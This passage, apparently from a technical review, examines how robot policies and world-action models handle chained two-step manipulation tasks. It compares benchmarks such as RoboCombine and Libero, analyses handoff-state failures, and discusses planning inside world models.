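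Such a test would also need a simpler baseline, in which π0.5 is told "put the fish in the pan" and then "put the garlic in the pan". If π0.5 completed both placements this way, the missing ability would be dividing up the task, and prediction might add little. If it still failed, the handoff state would be the more likely cause. Planning inside a world model, covered in a later section, is one possible remedy for either problem.

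The result for two objects comes from four simulated single-arm tasks, and Wilcox and colleagues trained only one version of each policy. Their overall ranking of policies is broadly similar to RoboArena's, which is based on people comparing policies on real robots. However, the rankings compare general ability, and Wilcox and colleagues have not tested whether the gap between one object and two is as large on a real arm.

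## Single skills chained into two-step tasks: the RoboCombine benchmark

The MESA results do not show whether π0.5 failed to place two objects because of the two-part instruction or because of the handoff state. RoboCombine, a benchmark from October 2026, distinguishes between these explanations by giving a policy one subtask at a time.

In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on RoboCombine. Two are world-action models, which learn to predict future images as well as the robot's actions. Even with the right instruction at the right moment, the best model completed both subtasks in only 19.7% of trials, and π0.5 did so in 1.6%.

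### Nineteen pairs of familiar subtasks

The training tasks come from a simulation of a two-armed robot. *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025) presents 50 of them, such as placing a cup on a coaster or turning a switch. Each training demonstration shows one task, but in the test the robot has to do two in a row, for example "place cup on coaster" and then "place bread in basket". RoboCombine has 19 such pairs, with 20 trials each, so every model gets 380 trials per condition. In 15 pairs, the robot moves or arranges objects in both subtasks. In the other four, it places something and then turns a switch.

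Some subtasks involve several objects. The 50 tasks include stacking three bowls, picking up two bottles and placing a pair of shoes, and one of the test pairs begins with sorting objects. The training data therefore include runs in which several objects move, whereas MESA's single-arm data include none. RoboCombine tests generalisation to new pairs of subtasks, not from one object to several.

Zhang and colleagues use two main measures. Ordered success is the share of trials in which the robot completes both subtasks in the right order. Transition conversion is the share in which it goes on to complete the second subtask, counting only trials in which it completed the first. If the robot completes the first subtask in 12 of 20 trials and goes on to complete the second in 3 of those, its ordered success is 3/20 = 15% and its transition conversion is 3/12 = 25%. If it then learned to complete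 the first subtask every time and its transition conversion stayed the same, its ordered success would rise to 25%, even though it had become no better at going on to complete the second subtask.

### How Motus and FastWAM predict and act

The two world-action models, Motus and FastWAM, start from the same pretrained 5-billion-parameter video generator and add a smaller network for actions. They differ in what they do while the robot is acting.

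Bi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Motus*, connect the video generator and the action network to a vision-language model. Given the current image oₜ and the instruction ℓ, Motus samples the next k images and actions together from

p(oₜ₊₁:ₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊₁:ₜ₊ₖ | oₜ, ℓ)

The model starts with random noise in place of both the images and the actions, and removes the noise in ten steps. At each step, the action network can use the partly formed images, and the video network can use the partly formed actions.

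Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, also train their model on future video and actions, but they block the action network from using the future images. When the robot acts, FastWAM generates no images. The video network processes the current image once, and the action network uses the result to sample actions from p(aₜ₊₁:ₜ₊ₖ | oₜ, ℓ). World modelling can therefore help FastWAM only through what the video network learned in training.

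The other two models, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, are VLAs and don't predict images. None of the four models compares possible actions by searching over imagined futures, which is the subject of the next section.

### Plan, switching moment and skill

Zhang and colleagues use three components to execute a composed task. A language model writes the plan, an ordered list of subtasks. A small network estimates progress on the current subtask from the front camera's image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and triggers a switch to the next subtask when the estimate passes a threshold. The policy performs the current subtask and receives only that subtask's instruction. The scene is not reset between subtasks.

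To find which part fails, they replace one at a time and see how much ordered success rises:

1. The system uses its own plan, its own switching moment and the original policy.
2. The benchmark supplies the correct plan.
3. The benchmark also supplies the correct switching moment.
4. A policy with improved training replaces the original one.

The comparison of the four models covers steps 2 and 3, so it doesn't measure planning errors directly. It also includes a condition in which the policy receives the whole two-part instruction and has to complete both parts without help. The first column shows published success rates on the 50 single tasks in uncluttered scenes, and the others show ordered success on the 19 pairs.

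| Model | Single tasks | Full instruction | Correct plan | Correct plan and switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7% | 10.0% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| FastWAM | 91.9% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Supplying the correct switching moment made little difference, and for Motus the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.44). Dividing the instruction helped Motus more, nearly doubling its success rate from 10.0% to 19.7%. The benefit may grow with the length of the task. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, a 2026 paper on handoffs between skills, a policy completed an average of 0.93 consecutive subtasks when one instruction listed 6 to 18 of them. It completed 7.35 when a system supplied the subtasks one by one, along with spatial prompts and recent images.

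Most failures remain even with the correct plan and switching. If the two subtasks succeeded independently at Motus's published rates, it would complete about 77% of the pairs. (This leaves out the pair that begins with sorting objects, for which there is no published rate.)

With 20 trials per pair, the results for individual pairs are unreliable. A model with a true success rate of 20% would score from 5% to 35% about 95% of the time. A single pair can also account for most of a model's successes. Placing a cup on a coaster and then a fan on a pad accounts for 15 of FastWAM's 23 successes, and another pair accounts for 8 of LingBot-VLA's 12. But Motus's 75 successes are spread over 15 of the 19 pairs.

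### What the ranking shows about world models

Motus's lead fits the idea that predicting the future helps a robot combine skills. But learning to predict video in training is not enough to make a robot good at new pairs, since FastWAM also learned to do this and did only slightly better than LingBot-VLA.

Generating the future while acting might explain the gap between Motus and FastWAM, but the models differ in other ways. Bi and colleagues pretrained Motus on about 230,000 recordings of people and more than 700,000 of robots, while Yuan and colleagues used no robot pretraining. Motus also contains a vision-language model. The RoboCombine results can't show which of these differences caused the gap.

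Better-matched experiments suggest that FastWAM's design is a handicap in unfamiliar situations. On the single RoboTwin tasks, Yuan and colleagues found no advantage in generating future video. FastWAM succeeded in 91.8% of trials, while two versions that generated future video succeeded in 90.6% and 91.3%. Removing video prediction from training lowered success to 83.8%.

In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of one model that differ only in whether the action network can use a representation of the future. On familiar tasks, the version with the representation scored 97.8% and the version without it scored 96.9%. When the camera, lighting, object layout or other conditions changed, the scores were 67.7% and 53.8%. On groups of tasks with no training data, both versions nearly always failed, scoring 6.3% and 2.1%. Most of the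 benefit didn't require clear images of the future. In one set of tasks, running the video network once over pure noise in place of the future images worked almost as well as generating them in full.

*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. It compares FastWAM with a model that first generates the future and then infers the actions, using the same video network and robot data for both. On three unseen tasks in simulation, FastWAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the other model in 96.7%. On three real tasks, the rates were 13.3% and 80.0%. In one of the real tasks, putting three blocks in a bowl, FastWAM placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never all three, whereas the other model placed all three in 85%.

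These experiments make it plausible that Motus benefits from representing the future as it acts, but they tested new scenes and tasks, not new pairs of familiar subtasks. A more direct test would be to run Motus on RoboCombine in the mode that leaves the future images as noise and generates only actions. This would show whether generating the images matters for new pairs. On single RoboTwin tasks with randomised scenes, this mode lowers success from 87.0% to 83.9%.

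Motus also doesn't outperform π0.5 on every benchmark. In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both models on single skills and tested them on new combinations with real robots. π0.5 succeeded in 15.8% of trials with one arm and 16.7% with two, compared with 10.8% and 7.5% for Motus. The combinations in *ATOM-Bench* mostly join a movement to conditions such as colour or number, so they test a different ability from chaining two subtasks.

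Success rates also depend on how researchers fine-tune the model. Bi and colleagues measured 43% for π0.5 on the single RoboTwin tasks, about half the rate in the table above.

### Training on whole sequences

The most direct remedy is to record demonstrations of complete sequences. Zhang and colleagues took a VLA trained on single subtasks and trained it further on a mixture of single-subtask demonstrations and a limited number of combined ones. They then gave it full instructions from three sets:

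| Test combinations | Ordered success |
|---|---|
| Seen in training | 40.0% |
| Partly overlapping with those seen | 15.0% |
| Disjoint from those seen | 4.4% |

The 40.0% is twice Motus's best result, so recording demonstrations of the exact combination helps a lot. Very little of that benefit carried over to other combinations, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised templates for whole sequences. The three sets contain different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the drop, but a real-robot version of the experiment, described below, makes this less likely.

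Training on complete sequences did lead to high success on new sequences in Wang and colleagues' experiment with objects, containers and buttons. Their 16 training tasks covered the possible pairings much more fully, and every task had the same three-part structure.

### Starting where another subtask ended

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the handoff state, which differs from the standard starting states in the single-subtask demonstrations.

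If this explanation is right, success should depend on the particular pair of subtasks, not just on how hard each one is, and it did. For example, Motus turned the switch in 84% of trials when that was the whole task. It completed the pair in 35% of trials when it first had to put bread in a basket, but never when it first had to place a container, a fan or a phone.

Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, found the same problem in simulated household chores. They trained versions of π0.5 on separate skills, then started each skill from a state saved from a demonstration. The robot picked up objects in 28 of 29 trials, opened doors in 7 of 7 and placed objects on surfaces in 6 of 6.

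When the robot had to perform the same skills in sequence, it completed an average of only 19.5% of the steps in ten longer tasks, with three runs per task. A skill could meet its own success criterion but leave the robot in a position that made the next skill difficult. For example, the robot might stop where it could see a can but not reach it, or open a door and lose sight of the next object. Some other failures occurred because the robot didn't find the right object.

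### Training from more varied starts

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Pose Robust Task Initialization (PRTI), trains each skill from a wider range of starting states. It takes states from the later parts of successful single-subtask demonstrations, when the arm is near an object or has just released it. For each skill, it keeps the states from which that skill is still possible, and a simulator produces new demonstrations that start there. If pᵢ is the usual distribution of starting states for skill i and qᵢ is the distribution of added ones, the policy trains on

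(1 − α)pᵢ + αqᵢ

with α = ½, so half the demonstrations start from the added states. No demonstration contains two subtasks in a row.

They applied PRTI to π0.5 but not to either world-action model, and tested it with the correct plan and switching. They compared it with randomly changing the starting states and with returning the arm to its standard pose between subtasks. Dividing ordered success by transition conversion gives the rate at which the robot completed the first subtask.

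| Version of π0.5 | First subtask completed | Transition conversion | Ordered success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 35.0% | 7.52% | 2.63% |
| Random variation in starts | 33.7% | 12.50% | 4.21% |
| Arm reset between subtasks | 31.8% | 29.75% | 9.47% |
| PRTI | 45.5% | 39.88% | 18.16% |

Resetting the arm roughly quadrupled conversion, so much of the handoff problem came from the arm's pose. Without resetting the arm, PRTI did even better, raising the number of complete successes from 10 to 69 out of 380. Random variation helped much less, which suggests that the added states have to resemble those a robot reaches.

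The handoff can't explain every failure, though. The base policy completed the first subtask, which comes before the handoff, in only 35.0% of trials. Published success rates for π0.5 on the same subtasks average about 80% in uncluttered scenes and 72% in randomised ones. The most likely reason for the gap is that a composed scene also contains the objects for the second subtask, so the policy has to perform the first subtask among an unfamiliar set of objects.

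With PRTI, π0.5 almost matched Motus's 19.7% without predicting any images. Varied starting states may therefore be an alternative to world modelling for this problem, or the two may work better together. PRTI also makes the test of combinatorial generalisation less strict, because some handoff states are no longer new. The policy still never trains on a complete pair, but it trains on each skill from states that resemble the ends of other skills.

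The problem predates VLAs. In *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) noted that widening the range of starting states had worked only for short sequences, because the range to cover grows as more skills are chained. They instead trained skills to finish in a narrower range of states. The method in *SkillWeave* (2026) needs no retraining. Near the end of a subtask, it samples several possible movements and chooses the one that brings the robot closest to the starting states in the next skill's demonstrations.

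Another option is to train each skill from the states in which the previous skill succeeded, as in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026). This suits a fixed sequence but becomes impractical when skills can occur in any order. Fifty skills form 2,450 ordered pairs, and *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026) notes that ten skills can form 5,040 sequences of four. PRTI avoids listing the sequences by using one shared pool of states.

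### Thirteen tasks on a real robot

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on 16 single subtasks with a real two-armed robot, then tested it on 13 sequences of two to five subtasks. The robot opened and closed a drawer, moved a persimmon and a cube between the drawer and several plates, and pressed buttons. Each method was tested five times on each sequence, for a total of 65 runs. The table gives average progress, where 1 means completing every subtask in every run.

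| Method | Seen sequences | Overlapping | Disjoint | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Full instruction, trained on whole sequences | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Correct plan | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Correct plan and switching | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Correct plan and switching, with PRTI | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Only the policy in the second row trained on whole sequences. Its progress fell from 0.57 on those sequences to 0.05 on disjoint ones. Difficulty doesn't explain the fall, because the disjoint sequences were the easiest for a policy that received one subtask at a time.

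These scores look far higher than the simulation results, partly because incomplete runs earn partial credit. In a two-step task, the robot earns 0.5 for completing the first subtask and 0.7 once it has switched to the second, even if it then fails. Under the same rule, PRTI's 18.16% in simulation would become a score between 0.37 and 0.48.

The robot also completed more tasks. For two-step sequences, each published five-run average can arise in only one way under the scoring rule, so the number of complete runs can be calculated from it. With the correct plan and switching but without PRTI, the robot completed 17 of 25 runs. Its success rates in separate tests of each subtask would predict about 16 of 25 if the subtasks were independent. The handoff therefore caused no visible loss in these five tasks, which may be why PRTI added only 0.05 to the overall score. With five runs per task, a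 change that small could also be chance.

The handoff states were probably more familiar than in simulation. A demonstration of closing the drawer has to begin with the drawer open, which is how opening it ends. The same few objects also appear throughout, and seven of the 13 sequences end with pressing a button, which depends little on where the other objects are. These tasks are closer to stitching than the simulated pairs.

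### A world model that finds the weak skill

A world model can also help identify which skill needs more training. *RoboCoach* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs each skill inside a world model that generates video of what the robot's actions would do. A separate network checks whether each subtask is finished, and the system logs the first one not finished in time. People then record more demonstrations of the subtasks that fail most often. Across 22 combinations of task and policy, success in the generated videos had a rank correlation of 0.84 with actual success.

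With 150 extra demonstrations on each of two real robots, success on the original tasks rose from 13.3% to 75.0% on one robot and from 40.0% to 83.8% on the other. On four new compositions, with 20 trials each, the improved skills averaged 35.0%, while a comparison policy scored 0%. The comparison policy received the same number of extra demonstrations, but they were spread evenly over the subtasks, and it used one shared set of weights instead of a separate set for each skill. The 35-point gap therefore reflects both the world model's choice of demonstrations and the benefit of keeping the skills separate.

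## Planning two-part kitchen tasks inside a world model

A robot can also search through a world model's predictions before it moves, though none of the models tested on RoboCombine does this. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) tested this approach on pairs of household subtasks that the demonstrations showed only separately. The robot completed both subtasks in 72.0% of trials, compared with 42.0% for the same system without the world model and 9.6% for π0.5.

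### Five pairs of subtasks

The experiment uses two parts of Libero, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. All the demonstrations come from Libero-90, which has 90 tasks. For testing, Zhang, Huang and Du chose five of the ten longer tasks in Libero-Long, the ones whose halves both appear in Libero-90 in the same scene.

Only one of the five tasks takes place in a kitchen. The robot has to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and then close the drawer. The other four are set in living rooms, where it has to move two objects, for example by putting two mugs on two plates. Libero-90 covers each of these moves as a separate task, so the step from one object to two resembles the one in MESA. But the objects for both halves are already in the scene during training, so unlike in RoboCombine, the robot doesn't have to work among unfamiliar objects.

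π0.5 succeeded in 95.8% of trials on Libero-90 after fine-tuning on 40 to 50 demonstrations per task. A vision-language model gave it one subtask at a time and changed the instruction when the first was finished. Even so, π0.5 usually stopped moving after the first subtask. It succeeded in 44% of trials on the drawer task, perhaps because the drawer is close to where the robot releases the bowl. On the four living-room tasks it averaged 1%, about as low as in RoboCombine under similar conditions.

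π0.5 also attempted the other five Libero-Long tasks, including three in kitchens. It never managed to put both moka pots on a stove, or to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. It turned on a stove and put a moka pot on it in 6% of trials. Its best result was 90%, for putting a book in a desk organiser, but Libero-90 contains almost the same task in a slightly different scene.

### How the planner chooses a movement

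World Action Planner uses a world model that generates one second of video from the previous three seconds and a proposed movement. Software calculates where the arm's joints would go and draws them as a stick figure from four camera angles. The world model receives these drawings and generates the rest of the scene. Since the drawings already show the robot's motion, the model mainly has to predict how the objects respond.

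The model's training data include demonstrations replayed with random noise added to the actions. The robot then takes different actions from similar states, which makes it harder for the model to learn to ignore the action. On Libero-Long, which was not in the training data, the similarity between the model's predictions and the true video was 22.1 decibels from the outside cameras, compared with 23.1 on Libero-90. A version that received the joint positions as numbers instead of drawings reached only 18.3 decibels on Libero-Long.

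In the two-mug task, suppose the robot has just put the white mug on the left plate. It must now fetch a yellow-and-white mug, but its gripper is above the plate, in a handoff state from which no demonstration continues. The planner proceeds as follows:

1. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, acts as the agent. It looks at the camera images and proposes a movement by marking the target point in several views. The planner calculates the point's position in space, and a controller works out the motor commands.
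2. The world model generates a video of the movement. The agent checks it for collisions or poor alignment and can shift the target along any of three axes.
3. The planner tries the corrected target and four points around it, each about half an object's width away. (It can also try three angles for the gripper.) For each candidate, the world model generates the movement and then the grasp that a separate grasping policy would attempt from there.
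4. The agent ranks the candidates by their final images. The robot makes the winning movement and then runs the grasping policy for real.

The grasping policy is a small diffusion policy trained on 30 demonstrations per Libero-90 task. It can grasp a mug from a familiar starting pose but can't reach that pose from the other plate, so the planner has to move the robot there. The planner replans at the start of each subtask, rather than continuously as in model predictive control.

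The predicted grasps help because several gripper positions beside a mug can look equally good until the fingers close. Adding these predictions raised success on the two-mug task from 54% to 68%.

### How much the world model contributes

The table gives success rates over 50 trials per task. SAILOR, an earlier method, uses the same world model as World Action Planner to search over variations of a policy's own actions. The agent without a world model carries out its first proposal directly.

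| Task | π0.5 | SAILOR | Agent without world model | World Action Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and tomato sauce in basket | 4% | 18% | 56% | 72% |
| Two mugs on two plates | 0% | 0% | 28% | 68% |
| Mug on plate, pudding beside it | 0% | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Soup and cream cheese in basket | 0% | 2% | 32% | 70% |
| Bowl in drawer, then close drawer | 44% | 54% | 48% | 72% |
| Average | 9.6% | 16.4% | 42.0% | 72.0% |

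The agent without a world model is the most useful comparison because it has the same vision-language model, grasping policy and controller as the agent with one, and its instructions warn it about common mistakes. The 30-point gap between the two therefore measures the combined effect of predicting outcomes and searching over them. Even without a world model, the agent scored 32 points higher than π0.5, though on the kitchen task it led by only two successes in 50.

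Zhang, Huang and Du also added the planning stages one at a time on the four living-room tasks. Letting the agent correct its proposal after one predicted video raised average success from 40.5% to 55.5%, about half of the eventual gain. Comparing nearby targets raised it to 64.0%, and adding the predicted grasps raised it to 72.0%.

A world model helps little if the candidate actions don't include the right kind of movement. SAILOR had the same world model but started from a policy that barely moved after the first subtask, so most of its candidates were useless. Good predictions aren't enough either. VLMPC, a planner that samples actions at random around a proposal, received the agent's initial proposal and used the true simulator instead of a world model, yet it succeeded in 36% of trials with 8 samples and 46% with 16, about the same as the agent without predictions. Alrasheed and colleagues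 similarly found that a planner could fail even with a perfect model.

The researchers tested whether the predictions were good enough for ranking actions by having the agent choose among the same candidates twice, once using predicted videos and once using videos from the simulator. The two choices matched in 82% of 50 cases from the composed tasks, compared with 52% for an earlier type of world model. The researchers point out that matching choices are necessary for good planning but not sufficient, because the agent could make the same bad choice both times.

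The world model's benefit may have little to do with combining subtasks, since it was larger on tasks that didn't combine any. With familiar objects in new places, success rose from 37.7% without the world model to 82.0% with it. When a real arm put a can in a basket, success rose from 10% to 65%, largely because the agent tended to drive the can into the basket's rim without the model. The world model seems mainly to correct inaccurate movements, which are a problem in composed tasks too. In the two-mug task, for instance, the first mug only has to stay on its plate while the robot fetches the second.

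Some of the lead over π0.5 may also come from moving the arm to a familiar pose, since resetting the arm between subtasks helped π0.5 in RoboCombine. The comparisons here don't include such a reset, so they don't show how much of the lead π0.5 could make up with this simpler method.

### Why planning could transfer better than imitation

Zhang, Huang and Du support their approach with a theorem about tasks that share the same physics but have different goals. Suppose there are |S| possible states, |C| tasks, H steps per episode and K training episodes. A planner that learns the physics can get within roughly 1/√K of the best possible reward on every task, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, there are cases in which the average shortfall is at least of the order of

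min(H, H|S||C|/K)

The number of tasks appears only in the second result because the planner can use each observed transition to learn about physics that all the tasks share. The imitator learns from an expert's action only what to do in one task, so more tasks mean fewer useful demonstrations for each.

The theorem assumes that the planner chooses its own actions while collecting data and can score success on each task. A robot with single-object demonstrations lacks both advantages. In World Action Planner, the vision-language model does the scoring. The theorem also treats every arrangement of objects as a separate state, so the planner has to visit an arrangement to learn what happens there. In the seven-object kitchen, it might have to visit all 128 configurations. The result explains how a planner can reuse learned physics for a new goal, but not how it could predict what happens in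 an arrangement missing from its data.

A second result covers a single planning step. With constants left out, the value lost by choosing an imperfect action is at most

h·N^(−1/d) + [ε_P − g − h]₊ + ε_E + ε_W + ε_R

g is the distance that the agent's correction can cover, and h is the distance that the search around it can cover. N is the number of candidates, d is the number of quantities searched over, and ε_P is the distance from the first proposal to the best action. Square brackets count as zero if their contents are negative. The last three terms are the errors in the agent's correction, the world model and the final ranking.

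The first proposal therefore only has to be close enough for the search to reach the best action. For a position on a flat surface (d = 2), halving the first term takes four times as many candidates, and the extra candidates don't reduce the world model's own errors.

### The cost of looking ahead

On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, the world model takes about 17 seconds to generate one second of video. Checking and correcting a proposal takes around 30 seconds, and searching nearby targets takes another two to three minutes. These delays may be acceptable at the start of a subtask if nothing in the scene moves in the meantime, but they are far too long to react to a slipping object.

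*Learning Primitive Embodied World Models* presents a faster system, PEWM, which generates only short videos of single movements. A vision-language model splits an instruction such as "pick up the yellow tape measure" into moving the gripper to the object, closing it and lifting. It also marks where each movement should start and end on the image. The world model generates a 32-frame video, and pose-estimation software reads the gripper's path from it. With denoising reduced to four steps, the model generates 12 frames per second.

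On three real-world tasks with a cup and cloths, none of them in the training data, PEWM succeeded in 43 of 60 trials. Success fell to 29 trials without the marked start and end points, and to 17 when the system also stopped dividing the instructions. OpenVLA, fine-tuned on the tasks, succeeded in 26. On nine RLBench tasks, PEWM averaged 68%, compared with 61% for UniPi, which generates a video of the whole task.

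These results support dividing a task into small movements, but all the tasks are short, so the results are little evidence that PEWM could move a second object after the first. PEWM also generates one video per movement and follows it, so its world model supplies the motion but doesn't help choose between alternatives.

*W2A* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the video model only during training, when a small action network learns to match a compressed version of the video model's internal representations. At test time, the action network runs alone and takes 55 milliseconds per prediction, about 21 times faster than a comparable system that keeps its video model.

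W2A averaged 95.9% on four groups of Libero tasks, against 84.4% for the same network without the training signal. On Libero-Long, the figures were 93.6% and 80.5%. These can't be compared with World Action Planner's 72.0%, because W2A trained on demonstrations of the Libero-Long tasks.

Zhang, Mu and colleagues give examples of new combinations but no success rate for them. After training on putting a banana in a basket and a white bowl on a plate, the real robot also put the banana on the plate and the bowl in the basket. Re-pairing familiar objects like this is the mildest kind of combinatorial test. The robot could fail with unseen objects or when familiar ones were in very different positions, and the researchers conclude that its generalisation is "still bounded by the support of the training distribution". They attribute this partly to removing the video model, which leaves the robot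 unable to look ahead in an unfamiliar situation. They didn't test a version with the video model on the same combinations.

### A picture of the finished scene

A written instruction can leave the desired arrangement unclear, so Gong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation*, added a picture of the finished scene. Their system, ViGAR, first generates an image of how the scene should look after the next subtask. A world-action model then generates a short video and the actions that lead towards that image. ViGAR updates the intermediate image before each new group of actions, so it doesn't need a separate signal that a subtask is complete.

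In two real-robot tests, the robot had to distribute fruit between two trays or put certain desk items in a box. Within each test, the instruction and starting scene stayed the same, and only the picture of the final scene changed. Average progress was 77.5% when the picture showed an arrangement from the demonstrations and 47.5% when it showed a new one.

The robot completed the whole task less often, finishing 25 of 40 trials with familiar arrangements and 12 of 40 with new ones. Seven of those 12 successes came from a goal that took only one step. On the three new goals with two to four steps, it finished 5 of 30 trials. It also completed the first step in only 60% to 70% of trials with new pictures, compared with at least 90% with familiar ones, so the handoff between subtasks can't be the only problem.

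The picture also makes the task easier, because it shows the model a combination that it would otherwise have to predict. RoboDreamer had the same advantage when it received goal images. A person using ViGAR would need a way to produce a picture of a scene that doesn't exist yet.

On familiar tasks in RoboTwin, the intermediate images raised success in randomised scenes from 22.5% to 67.0%. The versions with and without these images started from the same pretrained model and learned their actions from the same demonstrations. However, the network that generates the images had also trained on several large collections of robot data, which may account for some of the gain.

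### An agent that acts without predicting

A sufficiently good agent may not need a video model. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models direct control of a two-armed robot. The agent receives camera images and measurements of each object's position, sends a target pose for the gripper, and sees the result before choosing the next pose.

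GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, succeeded in 29 of 30 trials on a real robot, across ten tasks. Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open model, succeeded in 5. In simulation, the smaller model's plan had the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. Training on 40 simple simulated tasks raised the share of correct commands to 85%, and the model then matched GPT-6 Astra's 29 successes on the real robot.

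These tasks don't form a controlled test of unseen combinations, and the 40 training tasks include some with several objects. But the results affect how to interpret World Action Planner's 30-point gain. Its agent estimated positions by marking points in images, and the world model helped to correct errors in those estimates. An agent that moves more accurately, or that receives measured positions, would leave fewer errors to correct. Zhang, Huang and Du also tested GPT-5.4 as the agent on the tasks with rearranged objects, and the world model helped it about as much as it helped Gemini 3.0 Flash. They didn't test an agent as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

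Prediction also lets an agent find out that a movement would cause a collision without actually knocking the mug over.

### What the video models had already seen

World Action Planner, PEWM, ViGAR and W2A all build on models pretrained on large collections of general video. These probably include many scenes of people moving several objects, cooking or tidying up. If World Action Planner correctly predicts a scene with two moved mugs, it may have learned to do so from those videos rather than by combining two single-object demonstrations. The same problem applies to the vision-language models that plan and judge the actions.

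Labels in published tables can hide a method's pretraining. In the W2A comparisons, "scratch" means that a method used no robot actions from outside the benchmark, but it may have started from a pretrained video model. Pretraining data can also closely resemble the test. In *Riemann-1.0*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2026) trained a world-action model on robot data and more than 200,000 hours of first-person video of people handling objects. They then gave it instructions that paired familiar objects with different receptacles. Such a pairing can be missing from the robot demonstrations but appear many times in the human videos.

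Pretraining is not enough by itself. Cosmos Policy, a world-action model that also starts from a pretrained video model, succeeded in only 2.4% of trials on the five composed tasks. The earlier type of world model agreed with the simulator in 52% of cases and the other in 82%, although both started from the same pretrained video generator. How a system represents actions and uses its predictions evidently matters a lot.

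World Action Planner's results can't settle whether single-object demonstrations are enough, because its video model's knowledge may have come from other data. That makes little difference to someone who just wants a working kitchen robot. The source of knowledge is clearer for MOTO's world model, which learned only from kitchen recordings, but those recordings typically show four objects each. A cleaner test would be to train World Action Planner's video model from random weights on Libero-90 alone, then run it with the same agent and search.
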